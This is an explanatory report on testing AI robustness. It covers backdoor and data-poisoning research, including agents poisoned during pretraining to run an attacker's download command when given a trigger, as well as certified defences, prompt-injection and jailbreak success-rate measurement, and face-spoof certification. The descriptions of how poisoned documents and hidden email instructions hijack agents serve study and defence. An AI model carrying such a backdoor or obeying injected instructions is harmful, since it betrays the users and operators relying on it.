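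Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was designed to be hard. The result is of limited use to an assessor, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and an assessor usually has none. Kaneko makes no claim about detecting or removing a backdoor.

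### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor that nobody can detect to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The approach comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs.

If a program adds and subtracts numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, a user can still compute x + y reliably. The user chooses a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

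A defender wants a trustworthy prediction from a model that predicts a number, for an input x* that an attacker may have chosen. The method applies when the true values are close to a linear function of the input. It draws two random inputs on a straight line with x* and uses the model's predictions at those inputs to estimate the value at x* by extending them along the line. The inputs are drawn so that each, taken alone, looks like a typical input. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at x*, but cannot corrupt its answers for most typical inputs without making it fail an ordinary accuracy test. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

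If the two inputs are 8 and 10 units from x* and the model predicts 26 and 30, the slope is 2 per unit and the extrapolated prediction for x* is 10. Extrapolating magnifies errors in the model's predictions. With predictions of 25.9 and 30.1, the result is 9.1, so errors of 0.1 have become an error of 0.9. The problem is worse for inputs with many variables, because the random points tend to lie far from x*.

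Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The methods don't need access to the model's weights, and their only security assumption is about the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the attacker does not control.

This responds to the impossibility result, since an assessor could require the procedure and treat it as part of the product. It does not yet help with image classifiers or chatbots, because whether a picture shows a cat is far from a linear function of its pixels. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real systems.

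Randomised smoothing is a poor substitute. It can neutralise a backdoor whose trigger is small compared with the noise, but a developer who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. A malicious developer can also corrupt the model's answers all around a chosen input. The model then gives the same wrong answer for the noisy copies of that input, and smoothing correctly certifies the answer as stable.

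### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can measure how often the backdoor works and how much poisoned data it requires. They long expressed that amount as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. A language model with 13 billion parameters may train on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To poison 0.1% of that data, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of typical length.

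Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained every combination three times.

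Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger models were no harder to poison, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

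The pattern also held when the team fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

Later studies show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attack. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples made models reveal training data about equally often whether the fine-tuning set had 2,500 or 10,000 examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), however, reports that the share of poisoned examples determined the success of an attack that gives a model a hidden attitude towards a subject. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well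 as 4,000 among 10,000.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through the whole training process. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing a certain company's name require a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands.

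The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so an agent that issued it in a random 8% of attempts would score 93%.

When the trigger was a rare string of characters, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the data, or about 2,500 documents, cut the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. A standard therefore cannot assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

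Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command. Before agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

Detectors can find some poisoned models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for models that write text by filling in masked words. Across 40 poisoned settings, it had a detection rate of 99.3% with 5% false alarms, while the best earlier method reached 54.8%. But the settings cover only two known attacks. Like a score from a fixed set of evasion attacks, the figure may not hold against an attacker who designs a backdoor to evade the detector.

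### Certificates from a vote

A developer can also limit in advance how much damage poisoned examples can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate slices of the data and let them vote:

1. Assign each training example to one of k slices by a fixed rule that depends only on the example, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train one model on each slice, with fixed random seeds so that the same slice always produces the same model.
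3. Give each new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

Adding or removing one training example affects one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 250 models classify a picture and "cat" beats "dog" by 170 votes to 60, with 20 votes for other classes. In the worst case, each changed vote moves from "cat" to "dog" and reduces the lead by two. After 55 changes the result is 115 to 115, so the answer survives about 55 changed votes. The exact number is:

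$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\bigl(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}\{c'<c\}\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ is the number for a rival class c′. The term 1{c′ < c} accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower index. The certificate is 55 if "cat" has a lower index than "dog" and 54 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in another slice. The same vote therefore withstands 54 or 55 added pictures but only 27 altered ones.

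*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from so little data:

| Pictures | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes that half the test pictures provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
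| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

With 250 models, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on about 200 pictures and is right only 35% of the time, so a lead of 170 to 60 is far from typical. Using more models makes larger certificates possible in principle, but on CIFAR-10 it reduces both accuracy and certificate size.

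Attackers who can change only labels are much easier to resist, because every model can still learn from all the pictures without their labels. Trained this way, 1,000 CIFAR-10 models together had 89.0% accuracy, and their predictions for half the test pictures withstood 392 changed labels.

Better methods may not remove this drawback for general poisoning. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extended the approach to generated text and certified an agent's choice of tools with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

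### Evidence from the training process

A partition certificate gives an exact number, but a laboratory cannot verify it by testing the finished product. If a developer secretly trained all 250 models on the same data, the votes could look just as good, but the certificate would be invalid. The laboratory needs the training data, the rule for dividing it into slices and the random seeds so that it can repeat the training. For the 250 CIFAR-10 models, this takes about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. A second laboratory with the same software and hardware should get the same models and votes.

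The certificate also needs a limit on how many examples an attacker could have planted. For half the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the certificate holds against nine changes among the 50,000 training pictures, or 0.018%. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker editing Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of one large collection of training text, which is 15 times as large a share. Only evidence about where the data came from can support a tighter limit.

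Filtering training data offers partial protection. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' web crawlers in endless meaningless pages. Of 53 captured pages, one reached FineWeb, a public collection of training text whose filters keep about 3% of such pages. At that 3% rate, an attacker would need about 8,300 captured pages to place 250. But filters can miss well-written poison more easily than nonsense. In the same study, 93.6% of the code from another such tool passed the filters of a collection for training programming models, although two thirds of the code the researchers checked had defects.

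To guard against backdoors planted by the developer, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers used in training, or that several servers generate them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest. The developer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed training program, and producing this proof takes far more computation than the training itself. This approach works when the customer knows which program to run and only rents the computing power, but not when the customer is also paying for the expertise to design the training.

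To check whether a developer has met the AI Act's duty to address data poisoning, an assessor may therefore have to examine records and repeat parts of the training as well as test the product. This evidence can show that the developer took particular precautions, but it does not give a robustness score.

Operators can also limit the harm from a backdoor that nobody has found. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and restricting what the agent may do. A laboratory can test these controls without knowing the trigger by issuing a dangerous command and seeing whether the system blocks it.

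## Language-model agents: attack success rates that depend on the test

A language-model agent combines a chatbot's model with tools, so it can read emails, web pages and files and then send messages, run commands or make payments. Outsiders can attack such an agent without access to the model or its training data by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on safety tests published with its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an inbox in which one email has hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. A vulnerable agent forwards those messages as well as summarizing the inbox.

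In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules. Researchers measure resistance to both attacks in much the same way. They have no perturbation budget for text, so they attack the model many times and report the attack success rate. Few expect this rate to reach zero permanently. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

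### What a success rate is made of

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. In the contest, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to insert text. The attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide what had happened in its final answer. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

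These percentages depend on which harmful actions the attacks aimed to cause. In the contest, those actions were always close to the agent's task, such as marking an urgent email as read while sorting the inbox. Attacks that demand something unrelated to the task might succeed more or less often, a question Dziemian and colleagues left for later work.

Attack success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the contest could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The contest's success rate of 3.2% over all models is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%.

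A test also needs a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. In 32 of the scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attack counted as successful only if it passed the program's check and scored above 7 on every criterion. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. The other nine scenarios used only one of the two judges.

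Finally, the attack success rate depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose participants attack a model 900 times in a hard scenario, with a success rate of 1%, and 100 times in an easy one, with a success rate of 50%. Pooling all attempts gives 5.9%, but averaging the two scenarios' rates gives 25.5%. The contest pooled attempts, and its participants chose freely which models and scenarios to attack. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. However, the organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the success rate had no clear link to the number of attackers.

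Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. This extra knowledge supports their claim, but more skilled participants might have succeeded more often.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

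$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If p is 1% and k is 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who tries 100 times would then be more likely than not to succeed at least once against an agent that resists 99% of attacks.

Attempts are seldom independent, though. For example, suppose two agents each face 100 attack goals. Agent A has a 1% chance of failing on every goal at each attempt, while Agent B always fails on one particular goal and never on the other 99. Both have an attack success rate of 1% at one attempt. After 100 attempts per goal, attackers will have reached about 63 goals against A but only one against B. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

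Real agents lie between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of a Gray Swan benchmark with strong attacks:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred, evidently because some attacks on this model keep failing however often the attacker tries. The error can be much larger. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth. A tester who needs the rate for 200 attempts therefore has to measure it, because it can't be calculated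 from the rate for one.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports the conclusion that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker may do. Two conditions are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

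- Conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. A medical trial that compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had.
- Measurement validity: each rate must be an accurate measurement of its own probability.

The examples come from jailbreaks. In one published comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. But the new method drew 392 responses for each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the established method drew only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds 98% of the time. The comparison therefore fails on coherence, and the two figures cannot be used to tell which method is better.

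Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works as an attack. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times to Llama 2, a small, older model, with its settings adjusted to make the answers vary more. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had a success rate of 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

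The same 160 requests show a failure of validity. Chu and colleagues wrote them as examples of what AI companies forbid, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break it. A model that answers permitted requests like these gets a high attack success rate even though it has followed the policy.

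An imperfect judge can also make equally robust systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Such differences occur in practice. In an earlier study, two judges often labelled a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

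False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Success is easier to verify for agents than for chatbots, because a program can often check whether the agent sent the message or deleted the file. Judging text is more contentious. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from that model and the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

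Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to attacking models to find weaknesses. A single harmful response proves that the weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

### The developers' own figures

Many tests also use attacks that are not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with reported attack success rates near zero failed against adaptive attacks, as the image defences had years earlier.

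Anthropic's card of September 2026 relies on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests and ran itself. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they had worked on several models. The attacks are fixed, so nobody adapts them to the model under test. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, it was 9.2% with 15 attempts.

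OpenAI tests its models in its own environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from an August update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. These attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks that hid instructions in material the agent reads.

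Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an in-house method. Automated attackers make each injection as strong as they can, and testers then try it on varied conversations that the attackers have not seen. According to SecurityWeek, one adaptive attack in Google's research succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

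The table lists some of these figures alongside the contest result for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a test of Claude Opus 4.8 that VentureBeat describes.

| Model | Tester | Attacks | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | Fixed, September edition | Any success in 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | Fixed, September edition | Any success in 15 attempts | 9.2% |
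| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Fixed, July edition | Any success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | In-house tests | Each attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Adaptive, coding tasks | Each attempt | 7.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contest participants | Adaptive, by people | Each attempt | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | Adaptive, one email scenario | Result of an automated search | 53.6% |

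Sorting the table by its last column would not rank the models by robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with rates of 20.0% and 3.77%, and these don't contradict each other. A 20% success rate over 15 attempts is compatible with a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 1.3% to 20%. The single-attempt rate would be about 1.3% if each attempt succeeded in different cases, and 20% if every successful attack worked on the first attempt.

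OpenAI's models also rank differently in different tests. In OpenAI's tests, Sol did slightly worse than its sister models Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). But the July card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports that Sol was the most robust GPT-5.6 model on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Whether attacks adapt also has a large effect on their success rate. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5% of single attempts, while an adaptive attacking tool, also made by Gray Swan, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks. Product safeguards reduced the adaptive tool's rate to 2.09%. The 0.5% and 7.03% figures are not strictly comparable, because the fixed benchmark also covers tasks other than coding. But later Claude models were not most vulnerable on coding tasks in that benchmark,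 so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference.

Even the same benchmark can give different figures at different times. The success rate against Opus 5 for 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began running the tests with filters that pass some requests to an older model. A regulator that required a rate below 3% would have approved Opus 5 in July and rejected it in September.

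Those filters make it unclear exactly what the laboratory tested. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs switched to Opus 4.8, although the success rate was about the same with and without the switch. Anthropic left out its safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection, but it believes Gray Swan tested other companies' models as the public uses them, possibly with extra safeguards. All models on the benchmark could reason at length before answering, while most models in the contest could not.

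### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such testing. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the time had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the Institute's figures as ten minutes and seven hours, six months apart. The experts still broke every system they tested.

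Counting the hours experts need to find a working attack has some advantages over reporting a success rate. It measures the effort an attack takes, and the testing is adaptive because the experts change their approach until something works. Common Criteria evaluators also count time as one part of "attack potential", their score for the difficulty of an attack.

But the number of hours depends on the expert's skill and experience with similar models, and on the software that helps with the search. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red could cut the hours without any change in the model. The time also depends on the attacker's goal. Davies reports that experts needed five hours to obtain help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. These figures are for jailbreaks, so they don't measure how long it would take to hijack an agent through an email.

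Chance also plays a large part. Suppose that the ten minutes and the seven hours each come from one search, and that every minute of a search is equally likely to bring success. Two equally robust models would then produce an increase at least this large in about one of every 43 comparisons. The improvement is probably real, but the data fit any true factor from about 1.1 to 1,600. More searches per model, by different experts, would narrow this range.

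A search that finds no successful attack gives only a minimum for the effort needed to find one. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This does not make Fable 5 over 140 times as robust as a model that lasted seven hours, because some hours of testing are more productive than others. A hundred people who each spend ten hours learning how a system works may find less than one expert who spends a few weeks on it.

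### Useful for trends, weak as pass marks

All these measures are most useful when only the model changes. In the September edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, which used the same attacks and the same tester for both models, the attack success rate for 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. With one attempt, Fable 5.1 failed in five of 7,124 runs. Fable 5's rate of 0.6% would mean about 43 failures in the same number of runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The July figures for GPT-5.5 (20.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) are too close to count as progress.

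Such comparisons also show developers where a model's defenses need work. Fable 5.1's attack success rate for 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. Davies found only a weak link between capability and robustness, as did Dziemian and colleagues, so comparisons can also correct the assumption that more capable models resist attacks better.

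A falling attack success rate can still overstate progress if developers fit their models to known attacks, as can happen with image defences. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the full contest data on its own models to help improve them. Gray Swan tries to limit this problem by running new contests and updating the attacks.

A pass mark requires more than knowing reliably whether one result is better than another. If the limit were a 2% attack success rate within 15 attempts, Fable 5.1 would pass overall but fail on graphical interfaces, so the verdict would depend on the mix of tasks. The choice of attacks matters even more, because doubling the set by adding useless attacks would halve the success rate for a single attempt.

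The average success rate across attacks is also a poor measure of the harm the best attack can do. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If one attack in a thousand always works and the rest never do, the average is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can hijack the agents reading all thousand inboxes.

Very low attack success rates are hard to estimate from a small number of tests. *The Decoder* reports in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses such rare events and distinguishes gaps in the evidence that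 more data would close, such as this one, from gaps that would remain.

As with image classifiers, a standard could still use a fixed benchmark to reject weak agents. To confirm a rejection, a second laboratory would need the same versions of the model and its safeguards, and it would have to replay the successful attack several times because an agent's answers vary.

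## Face recognition: a working laboratory test against spoofing

Accredited laboratories already test face recognition against deliberate attacks, and companies advertise the certificates they receive. Most of these tests concern verification, in which a system compares a face with one stored picture to decide whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it, as does a bank when a new customer sends a selfie and a photo of a passport.

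An impostor can hold up a printed photograph of the victim, play a video of them on a tablet or wear a mask. Biometrics specialists call this a presentation attack, because the attacker presents something false to the camera. Many systems include a detector that checks for signs of a fake.

### One error rate for each kind of fake

The international standard for testing these detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3. Testers following it group fakes into species. A species consists of fakes made in the same way from different people's faces, such as paper masks that all follow one recipe. The two basic error rates are:

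$$\text{APCER}_s=\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}(1-R_i)\qquad\qquad \text{BPCER}=\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}R_i$$

R_i is one if the detector labels presentation i an attack and zero if it labels the presentation genuine. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of the N_s attacks of species s that the detector misses. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of the N_b presentations by genuine users that the detector wrongly flags as attacks.

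Testers report the first rate separately for each species, and the highest of these rates is the one that counts. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with printed photographs, of which none succeed, and 150 with paper masks, of which 30 succeed. The pooled rate is 10%, but an attacker who chooses a paper mask succeeds 20% of the time. Adding species that never work would lower the pooled rate further without changing the rate for paper masks.

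A detector that labels everyone an attacker misses no attacks, so a test has to limit false alarms as well as missed attacks. When a laboratory tests a complete system, an attack succeeds only if the fake gets past the detector and matches the victim's stored face. The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of attacks that succeed with one type of fake, called a species.

### 2,100 attempts with 210 fakes

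The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logins without passwords, runs two certification programmes for biometrics. One covers the biometric part of login devices, and the other covers checks of a selfie against an identity document. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts attacks by the effort they take:

| Level | Effort | Examples for faces | Species tested |
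|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no expertise, ordinary equipment | Printed photo, photo on a phone, simple deepfake made from one photo and shown on a screen | 6 |
| B | Up to a week, some skill | Video on a screen, paper mask, deepfake made from several pictures or a video | 8 |
| C | Over a week, experts, special equipment | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake | None |

An accredited laboratory then proceeds as follows:

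1. Recruit 15 people of different ages and genders, and enrol each of them in the system.
2. Choose the 14 species, tailor four of the Level B species to the product's technology, and get FIDO's approval.
3. Make one fake of each species for each person, or 210 in all.
4. Check the quality of each fake, for example by using it to get past another face recognition system that has no spoof detection.
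5. Present each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total. The product's settings stay the same throughout.
6. Count how often the system accepts a fake, separately for each species.

The fourth step reduces the risk that an attack fails because of its own flaws, a problem familiar from image classifiers. A mask that has fooled an unprotected system is at least a good copy of the face, although a better mask might still succeed where this one fails.

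The procedure gives the laboratory some freedom in choosing the species of fakes. For instance, each model of printer counts as a separate species, so one laboratory could choose a more varied set than another. FIDO's staff have to make sure that the species are roughly equivalent across laboratories. The laboratory also gives the vendor its recipes and materials list well before the test, so the vendor can tune the product to those fakes.

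### The pass limits

Version 4.1 of the rules, from January 2025, has these limits:

| Certificate | Highest success rate for any species | Successes allowed in 150 | Successes allowed in 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login devices, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | No separate limit |
| Login devices, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | No separate limit |
| Selfie against identity document | 7% | 10 | 84 (4%) |

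The product must also accept genuine users. Depending on the certificate, the false rejection rate must be below 5% or 7%, even at the upper end of an 80% confidence interval. For attacks, the laboratory compares the observed count with the limit, with no allowance for sampling error.

FIDO has tightened the limits over time. Under a January 2018 draft, a product could pass even if almost half the attacks using one type of spoof succeeded, as long as it did better on most other types. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that version 5.0 adds requirements for the selfie programme, including more test subjects at Level 2.

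Other tests based on the same ISO standard have used other limits. iBeta's Level 2 test allowed only 1% of attacks to succeed, with five species and up to $300 of materials for each, according to the laboratory's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022). Its typical fakes included silicone, latex and resin masks, which FIDO puts in Level C and does not test. A product could therefore pass one test and fail the other even if neither laboratory made an error, so a certificate means little without the name of the scheme and the level.

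iBeta also limits the time its testers have. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* explains that, in a Level 1 test of a detector alone, they get eight hours to make and use the fakes of each species. They aim for 150 attacks, alternating with 50 genuine presentations. Fixed limits on time and materials help make the attacks on different products comparable.

### What no successes in 150 attempts means

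Suppose that a laboratory makes 150 attempts with one species and none succeed. If each attempt had an independent probability p of success, this result would occur with probability (1 − p)^150. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{150}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/150}\approx 0.0198$$

Even with a perfect score, the true success rate of attacks could therefore be as high as about 2%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as three divided by the number of attempts.

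Even this limit may be too low, because the 150 attempts involve only 15 people. If a fake of one person's face always works and a fake of another's never does, ten attempts with the same fake provide no more information than one. The laboratory would then have only 15 independent results, and the upper limit would be 18%. The correct limit probably lies between the two.

The attack success rate is less certain for a product that only just passes. Ten successes in 150 attempts is a rate of 6.7%, but the 95% upper limit is about 11%, again assuming independent attempts. Real attackers can also try more than once, and FIDO's rules allow up to five attempts in a remote identity check. With a success rate of 7% per attempt, an attacker who made five attempts would get through in about 30% of cases.

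The requirement to pass on every species, however, makes the test harder to pass. If attacks from each of the 14 species have a true success rate of 5% against a product, it has an 87% chance of staying within ten successes on any one species, but only about a 14% chance on all 14. With a true rate of 3%, the chance of passing on all 14 is about 92%. Vendors therefore have to aim for a rate well below 7%, as the FIDO Alliance expects them to.

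These calculations apply only to the species tested, presented as they were in the laboratory. They give no limit for a new kind of mask, or for a previously tested photograph held at a different distance.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation

A large NIST comparison shows how much the kind of fake matters. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. They included nine types of attack and used five of them to test how well the algorithms detected impersonation. They kept the pictures secret to discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to particular attacks.

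The table gives the share of impersonation attacks missed when each algorithm was set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine pictures. The last column shows the results of one algorithm, from the company ID R&D, for all the attacks.

| Attack | Pictures | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm | ID R&D's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
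| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% | 42% |

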